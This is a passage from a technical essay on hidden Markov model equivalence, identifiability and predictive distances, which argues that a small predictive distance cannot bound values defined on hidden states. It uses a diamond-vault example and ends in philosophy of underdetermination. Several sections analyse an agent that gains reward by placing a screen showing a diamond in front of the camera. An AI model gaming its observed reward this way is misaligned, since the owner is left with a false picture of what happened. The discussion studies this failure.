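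The rotation leaves the predictions unchanged because the variables are independent standard normals, whose joint distribution is the same after any rotation. Two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 would instead fill a square. A 45-degree rotation would stand that square on its corner, and the sensors could generally detect the change.

### A test for equivalence

Two HMMs can be proved equivalent by checking a finite number of sequences. Zubia and Jansen cite a 1971 theorem by Paz that if two models with n and n′ hidden states differ in their predictions, they assign different probabilities to some sequence of at most n + n′ − 1 symbols. For two models with 20 states each and two symbols, there are still about 550 billion sequences of the maximum length, 39 symbols.

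A faster method uses linear algebra and builds on work by Schützenberger (1961), Paz, and Tzeng (1992). In Chen and Kiefer's version, each sequence w has a vector with one entry for every hidden state of both models. Each entry is the probability that a model in that state will emit w next. The probability that a model assigns to w is the average of its own entries, weighted by its initial distribution.

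1. Start with the vector for the empty sequence, in which every entry is 1.
2. For each vector kept so far and each symbol, compute the vector for the sequence with that symbol added at the front. This takes one matrix multiplication. Keep the new vector only if it is not a weighted sum of those already kept (the weights may be negative).
3. Stop when no symbol produces anything new.
4. For each vector kept, check that the two models' weighted averages are equal. The models are equivalent exactly when all of these checks succeed.

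The vectors have n + n′ entries, so at most n + n′ of them can be linearly independent, which means at most 40 for the two 20-state models. When the search stops, adding a symbol to the front of a sequence always gives a vector in the span of the kept vectors (the set of all their weighted sums). The vector for every longer sequence is therefore a weighted sum of vectors that passed the check. The two averages are equal for each of those vectors, so they are also equal for the weighted sum.

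For the two coins, each vector lists the single-state coin first, then p and q. The empty sequence gives (1, 1, 1). Heads and tails each give (½, ½, ½), which is half of that vector, so the search stops with a one-dimensional span. Both models' averages on (1, 1, 1) equal 1, so the coins are equivalent, whatever state the alternating model starts in.

A small change makes the test fail. If heads has probability 0.6 in state p and 0.4 in state q, and the alternating model is equally likely to start in either state, the vector for heads is (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), which is not a multiple of (1, 1, 1). The vector for two heads in a row is (0.25, 0.24, 0.24), which adds a third dimension. The averages agree on the first two vectors because each toss on its own is still fair. They differ on the third, because two heads in a row has probability 0.25 under the single-state coin and 0.24 under the alternating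 model.

Faigle and Schönhuth wrote that Tzeng's older algorithm doesn't work for HMMs that run forever, because it depends on sequences of finite length. They gave a polynomial-time test to replace a 1992 solution whose running time grew exponentially with the number of hidden states. Chen and Kiefer, and also Zubia and Jansen, have since used the older linear algebra for models of endless sequences, so the obstacle seems to have been smaller than Faigle and Schönhuth thought.

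### When do the observations fix the hidden structure?

The test compares two given models, whereas identifiability depends on all the alternatives to a single model. A model is *identifiable* if every model equivalent to it differs from it only in harmless ways, such as the names of the hidden states. Adding dummy states to any model produces an equivalent one, so identifiability is meaningful only once we specify which alternatives to consider, usually by fixing the number of hidden states, and which differences count as harmless.

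Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, considered chains in which each hidden state always shows the same symbol, but several states may share a symbol. They looked for quantities that the observed symbols determine, and described which transition tables of a certain kind produce the same observations. In a later paper with the same title, Gilbert counted how many of the transition table's numbers remain undetermined. For a chain with four states, two behind each of two symbols and none redundant, his formula leaves 4 of the 12 free numbers undetermined, so such a chain usually belongs to a continuum of chains that produce the same observations.

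Petrie's 1969 work led to a more hopeful answer for models in which each hidden state emits symbols at random and the next state doesn't depend on the symbol emitted. A two-state, two-symbol HMM of this kind can be rewritten as a four-state chain, with one state for each pair of hidden state and symbol. Its transitions and emissions have only four free parameters, compared with 12 for a general four-state chain, so there are far fewer alternative models to rule out.

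Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, gave a general method based on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. Given today's hidden state, the earlier symbols, today's symbol and the later symbols are independent. Their joint probabilities therefore form a three-way table that is a sum of simple products, one for each hidden state. Tune, Nguyen and Roughan (2013), in *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors*, explain why three pieces matter. A two-way table can be split into such products in many ways, much as many matrices M give the same MMᵀ. Under mild conditions, a three-way table can be split in only one way, apart from the order of the products and the scaling of their factors.

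The result of Allman and colleagues is *generic*, meaning that identification fails only on a set of parameter values with measure zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A model with randomly chosen parameters would almost certainly fall outside this set. The alternating fair coin falls inside it because its two states have exactly the same emission probabilities, and the switch does because its next position doesn't depend on its present one. Each of these conditions is an equation that the parameters must satisfy.

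But modellers choose their numbers deliberately. They set transitions to zero because a move is impossible, or give two states equal probabilities because the same camera is watching both, and such choices can put a model in the exceptional set. Models close to the set are identifiable, but identifying them takes a lot of data. For example, if heads has probability 0.51 in state p and 0.49 in state q, the frequencies of heads on odd and even days differ by only 0.02, and it takes about 10,000 tosses for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

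Tune and colleagues tried to find a condition for identifiability that has no exceptions. For each hidden state, they write the joint probabilities of the emitted symbol and the next state as a vector. They state that an HMM is identifiable, up to renaming and scaling, exactly when these vectors are linearly independent. The switch seems to be a counterexample. Its vectors, (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45), are linearly independent, but the switch with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 makes the same predictions.

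Even a model that is identifiable up to renaming may not settle what the owner wants to know. Model A can be written as an HMM with two states that never change, one emitting diamonds and the other empty pedestals. Any other two-state HMM that predicts the same observations is the same model with the names swapped. This is because any sequence that mixes the two pictures has probability zero, so each state must always emit the same picture and can never lead to the other state. A is therefore fully identified by this standard, but B has exactly the same three tables. The state that means "the diamond is there" in A means "the diamond is gone and the screen shows one" in B. Statisticians treat renaming as harmless because nothing in their tables depends on the names, but the owner's utility function does depend on what the names refer to.

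### How hard is it to find out?

Zubia and Jansen asked how much computation it takes to decide whether a given HMM is identifiable. They consider several versions of the question and show that all of them are in *PSPACE*, meaning a computer can decide them using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the running time may be exponential.

The method treats the numbers in an unknown rival model as variables and turns the equivalence test into polynomial equations in them. A rival exists if some real numbers solve the equations. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that can be translated efficiently into this form, and ∀ℝ contains the opposite problems, which require showing that no solution exists. The other classes in the table allow problems that combine "for all" and "there exists".

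| Version of the question | Upper bound | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model unique? | ∀ℝ | ∀ℝ-hard or coNP-hard, depending on the family |
| Is it unique up to renaming? | ∀∃ℝ | the same |
| Is it unique up to bisimilarity? | ∀ℝ | the same |
| Is it unique among models very close to it? | ∀ℝ | open |
| Is identification possible for almost all parameter values? | ∃∀ℝ and ∀∃ℝ | open |
| Is every model in a family unique? | ∀ℝ | no result given |

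How hard the problem is depends on which rival models the family includes. It is ∀ℝ-hard for families in which every entry of the three tables is a fixed number, a parameter, or one minus a parameter, and the same parameter may appear in several places. If each entry is either fixed or free to vary independently, except that rows must add up to 1, the problem is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that a logical formula can't be satisfied. Both results hold even with only two symbols, as with a camera that reports just "diamond" or "empty".

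Zubia and Jansen give an example that turns the question of whether equations have a solution into the question of whether a model has an equivalent rival. They start with the equations xy = ¼ and x + y = 1, and add a variable z that can only be 0 or 1. If z = 1, the original equations apply, and if z = 0, x and y must both be 0. They then build a machine whose probabilities of accepting certain words contain these expressions, and take x = y = z = 0 as the known model. This model has an equivalent rival exactly when the original equations have a solution, which they do here, at x = y = ½. Since Zubia and Jansen can convert such machines into HMMs, a fast test for identifiability would also be a fast way to decide whether systems of polynomial equations have solutions.

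The linear-algebra test quickly decides whether two HMMs make the same predictions, but there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether one is a relabelled copy of the other. Zubia and Jansen show that this second problem is as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same shape (graph isomorphism), which also has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

These are worst-case results, and some kinds of model are easy. Carlyle (1967), in *Identification of State-calculable Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied chains in which the current hidden state and the next symbol allow at most one next state. If the first symbol also reveals the starting state, an observer can track the hidden state exactly, and he found a simple finite construction for this case. Carlyle acknowledges that the condition is severe, and a vault with a hackable camera wouldn't satisfy it.

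### Models that contain only predictions

Another response is to choose one standard representative from each set of equivalent models. *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (Hayashi, 2018) describes what the models in such a set have in common. It reduces the space of distributions over a model's hidden states by ignoring differences that never affect an observation and keeping only what the model can reach from its starting point. Two models are equivalent exactly when an invertible linear map carries one reduced space onto the other and matches their starting points and the effect of every symbol. Hayashi credits this part of his theorem to Ito, Amari and Kobayashi. The single-state coin and the alternating fair coin both reduce to one dimension.

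A *predictive state representation* describes the reduced space using observable quantities alone. Instead of a belief about hidden states, it stores the probabilities of a few future sequences, chosen so that every other prediction follows from them. For the alternating coin with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a single number is enough: m, the probability that the next toss is heads. It starts at 0.5, and each toss updates it by a fixed rule:

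after heads, m becomes 0.24/m;

after tails, m becomes (0.76 − m)/(1 − m).

These two rules reproduce all of the model's predictions and contain neither p nor q. Modellers can choose different future sequences to store, so the representation is unique only if they follow a convention, such as taking the shortest sequences first.

*Causal states* need no such convention. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after both. For a fair coin, all pasts belong to one causal state, whether or not the model has a hidden state that alternates. The current causal state and the next symbol always determine the next causal state, the property Carlyle required of hidden states. However, a model built from causal states may be much larger. The 0.6/0.4 coin has only two hidden states, but m can take infinitely many values as tosses accumulate, and each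 value is a separate causal state.

Predictive state representations stay small in such cases, but their coordinates need not correspond to possible hidden states. Dharmadhikari (1963), in *Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, constructed a process whose dimension, measured in a similar way, is smaller than the number of hidden states in any Markov chain that could produce it.

For the vault, the representation is again a single number, the probability that the next picture shows a diamond. It starts at 0.9 and becomes permanently 1 or 0 after the first picture. Models A and B both reduce to this representation. The reduced model has no variable for whether the diamond is on the pedestal, so the owner's utility function is undefined on that model.

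## What does a small predictive distance guarantee about values?

If the owner cared only about the pictures, the reduced model would be all she needed, and a small predictive distance between two models would guarantee that they give her nearly the same expected utility.

### Values defined on observations

Let u be a utility function on observation sequences with values between 0 and 1, and let Q and Q′ be the observation distributions of two models. The difference in expected utility is

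E_Q[u] − E_Q′[u] = Σ (Q(ω) − Q′(ω)) u(ω), where the sum runs over every ω in Ω.

Suppose we leave out every sequence to which Q gives less probability than Q′. This can't make the sum smaller, because those terms are negative or zero. Replacing u(ω) by 1 in the remaining terms can't make it smaller either. We are left with the total amount by which Q exceeds Q′, which is the total variation distance. The argument also works with the models swapped, so with Pinsker's inequality we get

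|E_Q[u] − E_Q′[u]| ≤ TV(Q, Q′) ≤ √(KL(Q‖Q′)/2).

If u is the share of days on which the picture shows a diamond, its expected value is 0.9 under model A and 0.89 under model C. The gap of 0.01 equals their total variation distance. If utility runs from 0 to M instead of from 0 to 1, both bounds grow by a factor of M. If utility has no upper limit, there is no guarantee, because moving a probability of 1/n from an outcome worth 0 to one worth n changes expected utility by 1, however large n is.

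The guarantee extends to an agent that chooses between plans. If the two models' predictions are within ε of each other in total variation under every available plan, then the plan with the highest value under the first model is at most 2ε worse than the best plan under the second. This is because switching models can lower the chosen plan's value by at most ε and raise the best alternative's by at most ε. But the predictions have to be close under every plan, including those nobody has tried. Two models of the vault can give the same predictions about what the owner will see if she keeps watching the camera, but different predictions about what she will see if she opens the door.

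Over long periods the total variation bound is often useless. Models D and E, in which a museum borrows the diamond at random, are about 0.90 apart over 10,000 days. Wasserstein distance does better for utilities that change gradually. Call u *Lipschitz* with constant L if |u(ω) − u(ω′)| ≤ L·ρ(ω, ω′) for any two sequences, where ρ is the ground cost. For any coupling (X, Y) of the two distributions,

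|E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)]| ≤ E|u(X) − u(Y)| ≤ L·E[ρ(X, Y)].

With the optimal coupling, the right-hand side equals L times the Wasserstein distance. By Wasserstein duality (the second formula for the distance given earlier), no smaller bound holds for every u with Lipschitz constant L.

When the ground cost is the share of days that differ, the share of days showing a diamond has L = 1, so its expected values under D and E are within 0.01 of each other over any number of days. For a bonus of 1 that the owner receives only if at least 8,950 of 10,000 pictures show a diamond, L is 10,000 and the bound is 100, because a single picture can decide whether she receives it. The expected bonus differs by about 0.90 between the two models.

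AIXI's rewards are values of this kind. They arrive on an input channel, so they are part of the observation sequence, and the bounds apply once we scale the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. De Blanc objected that such a reward is only a proxy, which the agent may manipulate. Suppose that in the vault, guarding the pedestal gives a 0.9 chance of pictures of the diamond, and hanging a screen in front of the camera makes them certain. An agent that values the pictures will hang the screen. Two models that are close in predictive distance will give this plan similar values, and both values will be wrong by the owner's standards.

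### Why hidden values break the guarantee

The owner's own utility function depends on where the diamond is. For values like hers, a short argument rules out any similar guarantee.

**Proposition.** Let V assign an expected utility to each model, and let d be a pseudometric on models. If V is continuous under d and d(W, W′) = 0, then V(W) = V(W′).

**Proof.** Suppose V(W) and V(W′) differ by g > 0. By continuity, there is a positive radius around W within which every model's value is within g/2 of V(W). W′ is at distance zero from W, so it lies inside that radius. Its value is therefore within g/2 of V(W), which contradicts the assumption that the two values differ by g.

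Every predictive distance is zero between models that make the same predictions, so if an expected utility differs between two such models, it is discontinuous under every predictive distance. This also holds for KL divergence, which is not a pseudometric, because the proof uses neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality.

| Pair of models | Total variation | Difference in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
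| A (0.9) and B (0) | 0 | 0.9 |
| A (0.9) and C (0.89) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B (0) and C (0.89) | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The pair with the smallest distance has the largest difference in value. Every other model, including C, is exactly as far from A as from B, so comparing A and B with a third model doesn't help tell them apart.

Replacing KL with a more sensitive measure doesn't help either. The most sensitive predictive distance is 1 whenever two models' predictions differ at all, and 0 otherwise. Under this distance every function of the predictions is continuous, even one that jumps when some probability passes 0.9, because a ball of radius ½ around a model contains only models with identical predictions. But A and B make identical predictions, so the distance between them is still 0. The same is true of the adapted Wasserstein distance, which accounts for when information arrives.

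If every probability distribution over S counts as a possible model, every utility function has this problem except those that depend only on the observations. Any other utility function assigns different utilities to some pair of histories s and s′ that produce the same observations. A model that assigns probability 1 to s and a model that assigns probability 1 to s′ then make the same predictions but have different expected utilities.

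Here the value jumps at any model that gives positive probability to a history with a twin of different utility, because moving that probability to the twin changes the value without changing the predictions. In the example of the faint evening light-meter reading, the value of the gamble jumped only at the point where the hint disappeared.

We can also locate the failure inside the calculation of expected utility. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay about agents that cannot see their own reward, describes a way to turn a hidden reward into a visible one, which is to replace it with its expected value given what the agent has observed. Write û_W(ω) for the expected utility under model W after observing ω. Then V(W) = Σ Q_W(ω) û_W(ω), which looks like the expected value of an ordinary observation-defined utility. For two models,

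V(W) − V(W′) = Σ (Q_W(ω) − Q_W′(ω)) û_W(ω) + Σ Q_W′(ω) (û_W(ω) − û_W′(ω)).

The left-hand sum measures how much the two models' predictions differ, so total variation bounds it. No predictive distance bounds the right-hand sum, which measures the difference between what a believer in each model would infer from the same pictures. For A and C, the left-hand sum is 0.01 and the right-hand sum is zero. For A and B, the left-hand sum is zero, but the right-hand sum is 0.9 because a video full of diamonds is worth 1 to someone who believes A and nothing to someone who believes B.

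### Valuing only what an experiment could reveal

A designer can keep continuity by requiring models that predict alike to have the same value. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* takes this approach, though its proposal is much less crude than rewarding an agent for pictures.

The essay starts with a problem that no agent can learn to solve. In terms of the vault, suppose an agent pulls one of two levers each day. One keeps the diamond safe for the day, and the other drops it down a chute, after which somebody returns it overnight. The camera is off, so the agent never learns which lever is which. If it starts with even odds, it expects to save the diamond half the time whatever it does, whereas an agent that knew the levers would save it every day. The shortfall, called *regret*, is ½ per day and never shrinks. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value removes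 the regret, but only because the informed agent must then value the levers as if it didn't know which was which.

To exclude such cases, the essay defines a state of the world as the probabilities of everything the agent might observe under each possible course of action from now on. Reward must then be a continuous and *affine* function of this state, where affine means that an even mixture of two states gets the average of their rewards. The essay proves that any such reward is the expected score of some experiment that is sure to end, and that any experiment of this kind with a bounded score defines such a reward.

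The agent doesn't have to run the experiment all the time. In the essay's example, an agent wants paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the shutter to look makes the machinery inside jerk and ruins the paperclips, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. In the vault, the owner could value the probability that the object on the pedestal would scratch a sapphire plate if she tried it. Models A and B predict the same pictures but different results for this test, so they are no longer equivalent if the test is among the observations.

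This seems to capture a good deal of what the owner wants. Its weakness is with facts the agent cannot check. A dead agent observes nothing, so all worlds after its death count as one state with one reward. The essay gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can only save someone by blocking the bullets itself. The robot could not prefer a world in which the person then survives to one in which they don't. People have such preferences too. A later commentary on *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care whether the names were really there, though we might never find out. Both examples involve ordinary facts that are merely out of one agent's reach, so they avoid the objection that a value is confused if no possible experiment bears on it.

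Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, checked 63 small planning problems, most from a standard collection, to see how often hidden rewards go beyond what the observations reveal. Each problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is like an HMM except that the agent's actions affect the hidden state and each state carries a reward. A predictive state representation of a POMDP gives the right probability for every observation under every sequence of actions. They proved that a weighted sum of its predictions also gives the right expected rewards exactly when the list of rewards for the hidden states is a weighted sum of the lists of probabilities that those states give to future observations. This condition fails in 8 of the 63 problems.

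In one of the eight, an agent walks along a corridor of five cells. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between, but carrying a load has no effect on anything it sees, so the representation merges the ten hidden states into five pairs. The agent earns a reward for loading when empty and for unloading when full, so it should walk back and forth. On the merged states, the best approximation to the reward gives half a point at either end, loaded or not, and the best plan for that reward is to go to one end and stay there. Under the true rewards, this plan averaged 0.6, compared with 4.5 for walking back and forth and 1.2 for moving at random. Under the approximate rewards, staying at one end scored 9.1 and walking back and forth scored 2.6.

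Baisero and Amato fix this by storing expected rewards next to the predictions, which works, but somebody has to supply the rewards from outside the observations. Baisero and Amato call the 8 failures a non-trivial number. Predictions were enough in 55 problems, though, so one could equally conclude that hidden values usually show up somewhere in the observations.

I don't find that figure very reassuring, because the test concerns a single model known to be correct. Models A and B of the vault both pass it. Under A, the probability that the diamond is there equals the predicted probability of a diamond picture. Under B, the probability that the diamond is there is always zero, which is also a weighted sum of predictions, with every weight zero. Each model has its own rule for calculating the owner's utility from the pictures, and the observations don't determine which rule to use.

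### What an assumption about the camera buys

Even when the predictions don't determine a hidden value, they may confine it to a range. Statisticians call this *partial identification*. Suppose the owner knows that the video shows a diamond throughout with probability 0.9 and an empty pedestal throughout with probability 0.1. Let p be the probability that the diamond is really there throughout, and for simplicity suppose that it is otherwise absent throughout. Then

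p = 0.9 − a + b,

where a is the probability that the diamond is gone and the video shows one, and b is the probability that the diamond is there and the video shows an empty pedestal.

With no assumption about the camera, a can be anything from 0 to 0.9 and b anything from 0 to 0.1, so p can be anything from 0 to 1. Model B is at the bottom of this range. A model in which the diamond is always safe and a fault blanks the picture one time in ten is at the top. Watching more vaults of the same kind would give the owner a better estimate of the 0.9, but it would not narrow the range.

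Suppose the camera and the diamond disagree with probability at most δ, so that a + b ≤ δ. Then p is within δ of 0.9. If δ is 0.02, p is between 0.88 and 0.92, and the assumption excludes model B, where the probability of disagreement is 0.9.

The same reasoning works for other utilities. Let U be a utility on hidden histories, and suppose there is an observation-defined utility u, with values between 0 and 1, such that the expected size of the difference between U and u is at most δ under both models. Each model's expected U is then within δ of its expected u, and the two expected values of u are within the total variation distance of each other, so

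|V(W) − V(W′)| ≤ TV(Q, Q′) + 2δ.

If two models are 0.01 apart and δ is 0.02, the owner's expected utility differs between them by at most 0.05. A small predictive distance therefore limits the difference in expected utility again. But V is strictly continuous only if δ is zero, because two models that predict alike can still differ in V by up to 2δ.

Other assumptions lead to other ranges. A thief has a reason to fake a diamond but not an empty pedestal, so the owner might rule out the second kind of error. Then b is zero and p is at most 0.9, but it could still be as low as 0. If she knows instead that the video is wrong in exactly 5% of cases, whether or not the diamond is there, she can solve 0.9 = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) to get p ≈ 0.944. The pictures can refute an assumption like this. With an error rate of exactly 20%, for example, at most 80% of videos would show a diamond, which is fewer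 than she sees. But no set of pictures could refute the assumption that disagreement is at most δ, because a perfectly accurate camera satisfies it and could produce any set of pictures.

She might get δ from experience with cameras or by inspecting this one. This evidence is useful, but it consists of more observations, and she has to assume something about how those relate to the hidden facts.

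The assumption also has to hold for the plan the agent chooses, which is a stronger requirement than holding on average across plans. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, and in 999 of them the camera is faithful and shows a diamond with probability 0.9. The remaining plan removes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that always shows a diamond. For a plan picked at random, the probability of disagreement is one in a thousand. But an agent that looks for the plan with the best pictures will pick the screen, where disagreement is certain. A δ estimated from ordinary use of the camera is therefore a poor guide to the probability of disagreement when an agent is searching for good pictures.

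### The pointers problem

It was easy to state the assumption about the camera because "the diamond is on the pedestal" means the same thing in every model of the vault. A person and a machine may share no such phrase. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth starts from the claim that human values are functions of latent variables in human models. A person's latent variables feel to her like real things that she can learn about, and in that sense they point at something. Wentworth asks which variables, if any, in the world or in another agent's model correspond to them, and what "correspond" would mean.

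A machine trying to help her may make wrong predictions if it plans with her model of the world. If it plans with its own better model, that model may not contain the inputs to her utility function. The machine could use a predictive distance to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using her model, but not to identify which of its own variables, if any, she cares about.

Wentworth argues that an agent can act on its utility without calculating it, so it can have values over quantities that it could never calculate, such as the happiness of everybody alive. If its utility is a sum with one term per person and a decision affects only one term, the agent can compare its options by looking at that term alone, even though it still values the others.

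The obvious solutions have trouble with the difference between the facts and her view of them. The machine might show her pictures of possible worlds and ask her to rank them. In Wentworth's example, one of these worlds contains a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, she will rank that world as highly as a similar peaceful one. If she gives lower rankings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the machine may conclude that she wants genocides kept quiet. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but then she would have to foresee their consequences, and some actions may not fit into her model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's. Observing her behaviour isn't enough either, because it depends only on her estimates and gives no information about how much she values people her choices never affect.

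Wentworth sees some reason for hope. The concept of a tree describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about others. He expects that even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise the pattern, because it is useful for prediction. If most of what people value is like this, a machine that predicts well will probably have variables that match what they value. This hope is reasonable for trees and perhaps for diamonds in general, but less so for the diamond in the vault, because when the pictures are all there is to predict, a model with a real diamond and a model with a screen predict them equally well.

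### An agent that never changes its ontology

Perhaps the agent should never change its ontology. If its prior and its utility function are both written in one fixed ontology, every hypothesis it can believe already has a utility, and nothing needs to be translated. Learning then only moves probability between histories the prior already included.

A review posted under *The Pointers Problem* works this out formally. The reviewer, who also wrote *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, points out that people learn, so a person's world model is better understood as a prior over many models. The agent has one permanent *ontological model*, with a set of states S₀ and a reward r for each. It is deliberately imprecise, allowing a range of probability distributions over what happens next. Each hypothesis in the prior is a more detailed model with its own states S and an interpretation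 map ι from S to S₀, so the reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). The map has to respect the dynamics, meaning that a hypothesis translated into the terms of S₀ must behave in a way that the ontological model allows.

For the vault, S₀ might contain just "there" and "gone". A hypothesis about carbon atoms would come with a map that returns "there" whenever enough of the atoms form a crystal on the pedestal. The agent could then learn atomic physics without having to redefine its values.

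The reply works, and in a sense it also restores continuity, though under a measure that is not a predictive distance. When two models share the same set of histories, we can compare the probabilities they give to whole histories instead of to observations. The proof at the start of this section then shows that expected utilities differ by at most the total variation distance between those probabilities. If a history records where the diamond is and what the pictures show, models A and B are at distance 0.9 by this measure, because the only history to which both give positive probability is the one with no diamond and an empty pedestal in every picture, which has probability 0.1 under both.

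Somebody still has to do the translation in advance, by supplying an interpretation map for every hypothesis. De Blanc considered a similar arrangement, in which a programmer specifies utilities for one ontology and a procedure translates them to all the others before anyone turns the agent on. He also noted that programmers will understand an ontology they designed, but not necessarily one that an agent learned from experience. If the prior doesn't include a natural description of the true physics, the agent may still find a way to predict its observations, for example by supposing that its classical atoms make up a computer that simulates quantum mechanics. Its utility function would still be well defined, but it would be about the atoms in that imaginary computer.

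The interpretation map also raises the camera problem again. A and B have identical tables when written as HMMs, so they can differ only in their maps. Whether the agent can consider B depends on how tightly the ontological model ties pictures to diamonds. If the model requires that a missing diamond produces diamond pictures at most 5% of the time, it rules out B. That requirement is again an assumption about the link between hidden state and observation, and if there is a screen in front of the camera, it prevents the agent from considering the true explanation. The reviewer suggests that the ontological model might do better without rigid assumptions about observations, and a loose enough model will allow B again.

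The reviewer thinks a machine given a person's values should use her prior as well as her utility function, so that relying on it is rational by her own standards. But then it is unclear how the machine could do better than she does. The reviewer suggests it could, because it has different inputs and outputs, including access to a computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses. Better inputs would also help with the vault, if one of them could detect the screen.

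Without such an input, an agent with the fixed ontology keeps its prior over A and B. Suppose it gives probability w to A and 1 − w to B. Its expected utility is then 0.9w. Both models assign the same probability to every video, so Bayes' rule leaves w unchanged however long the agent watches. An agent with w = 0.99 and an agent with w = 0.01 have the same ontology and utility function and will make the same forecast for every picture, but their expected utilities are 0.891 and 0.009. The reviewer lists as an open question what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when some of its hypotheses are observationally indistinguishable.

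## Is there a real difference between such models, and can evidence or simplicity decide it?

The agent with w = 0.99 and the agent with w = 0.01 agree about every picture. Philosophers of science have long debated such cases, which they call *underdetermination*. Evidence underdetermines the choice between two theories if scientists can never use it to choose responsibly between them. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, sort the possible reactions. An agnostic suspends judgement, and a fideist believes one of the theories anyway, on faith. Others argue that there is a good reason to prefer one theory, such as its simplicity. One can also deny that there are two theories at all, as we would if one were just a German translation of the other.

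The owner of the vault can't be agnostic for long, because she needs a value for w to calculate her expected utility, which is 0.9w. If a dealer offers her a guaranteed utility of 0.5 for the contents, she should accept if w is below about 0.56 and refuse if it is above, so either answer commits her to a view about the screen.

### Quine's exchange of terms

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, asked whether every scientific theory has a rival that makes the same predictions but contradicts it. One easy way to make such a rival is to swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. If neither word affects any report of an observation, the predictions stay the same, but the new theory affirms things about electrons that the old one denies. Quine didn't think this should count, since an ordinary person would say that the two versions are the same theory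 with two technical terms switched. He wanted rivals that no reinterpretation of the predicates, "however devious", could reconcile, and he left open whether our whole system of beliefs about the world must have one.

Johannesson (2022), in *Quine’s Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that a theory has genuine rivals if it is consistent, a computer could list its axioms, and it postulates infinitely many theoretical entities. The proof idealises a theory as a set of sentences in first-order logic whose predicates divide cleanly into empirical and theoretical ones.

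Models A and B closely resemble Quine's exchange. In A, the camera shows a diamond because there is one on the pedestal, and never because there is a picture of one on a screen. In B, it is the other way round. Exchanging the phrases "a diamond on the pedestal" and "a picture of a diamond on the screen" turns each model's account of the camera into the other's, which is why the two models have identical tables when written as HMMs.

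If people observed only the pictures, exchanging the terms would make no difference to any observation, and Quine's test would seem to make A and B a single theory in two vocabularies. But the test doesn't apply here, because people also handle diamonds and screens elsewhere. If the owner exchanged the two phrases consistently, she would have to say, falsely, that her engagement ring holds a picture on a screen.

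### Van Fraassen's minimum

Bas van Fraassen holds in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that all their claims about observable things are true. On this view, which he calls *constructive empiricism*, accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

His best-known example is Newton's mechanics, in which every object has an absolute velocity that no experiment can reveal. Acuña's *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence* uses T(v) for Newton's theory plus the claim that the solar system's centre of gravity moves through absolute space at the constant velocity v. Newton believed T(0). If T(0) is empirically adequate, so is T(v) for every other v. A realist, who takes a good theory to be a true description of the whole world, has to believe that exactly one of these infinitely many theories is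 true, but has no evidence about which. A constructive empiricist can accept Newton's mechanics without choosing a value of v.

Critics reply that even believing a theory is empirically adequate goes beyond the evidence, because that belief covers observations nobody has made yet. Van Fraassen agrees that the belief is a risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he answers that this is the smallest risk that lets us take full advantage of our theories, and that taking it gives us no reason to take the larger risk of believing them true.

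Van Fraassen's "observable" means observable by people, which is much broader than "recorded by this camera". Anyone who walked into the vault could see whether there was a diamond on the pedestal. A and B therefore disagree about something observable, even if nobody is observing it, and they can't both be empirically adequate. So constructive empiricism doesn't imply that the owner should believe the forecasts of the pictures and have no opinion about the diamond. It would give her a reason for indifference only if she cared about something unobservable, like absolute velocity.

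### Could there be only one theory?

Acuña denies that Newton's mechanics leaves us with rival theories to choose between. Absolute velocity plays no part in deriving any prediction, which strongly suggests that it doesn't represent anything physical. A later formulation, neo-Newtonian space-time, leaves it out. There, a point of space has no identity from one moment to the next, so "the same place as yesterday" has meaning only relative to some object. Acceleration is still well defined but absolute velocity is not, so the infinitely many rivals become one theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, however, there is no general guarantee that such a formulation exists.

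John Norton has a more general argument, which Frost-Arnold and Magnus reconstruct. If somebody can prove in a few pages that two theories make the same predictions, the proof must rely on some similarity between their theoretical structures. If each structure can be converted into the other without loss, the theories are probably the same. Otherwise, one of them has extra structure that adds nothing to its predictions, and we have a reason to discard that structure. Frost-Arnold and Magnus give the example of standard particle physics plus an undetectable dragon in a garage.

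They don't think this settles every case, because a later century might invent a "dragonometer". They suggest treating two rivals as one theory only if there is no evidence that future observations will distinguish them and the extra structure doesn't help scientists develop the theory. Einstein's example of a magnet and a coil in relative motion meets both conditions. Earlier physicists explained the current one way if the magnet was moving and another way if the coil was, and Einstein concluded that these were two descriptions of the same situation. A and B fail the first condition, because the owner can already check for the diamond with her own eyes.

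Even when two theories translate perfectly into each other, philosophers disagree about what this implies for what exists. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, discusses two theories of the geometry of space-time. One of them mentions only points, and replaces talk of a line with talk of two points on it. The other mentions only lines, and replaces talk of a point with talk of two lines that cross there. Anything that can be stated in one theory has a translation in the other. LeBrun shows that three plausible claims can't all be true:

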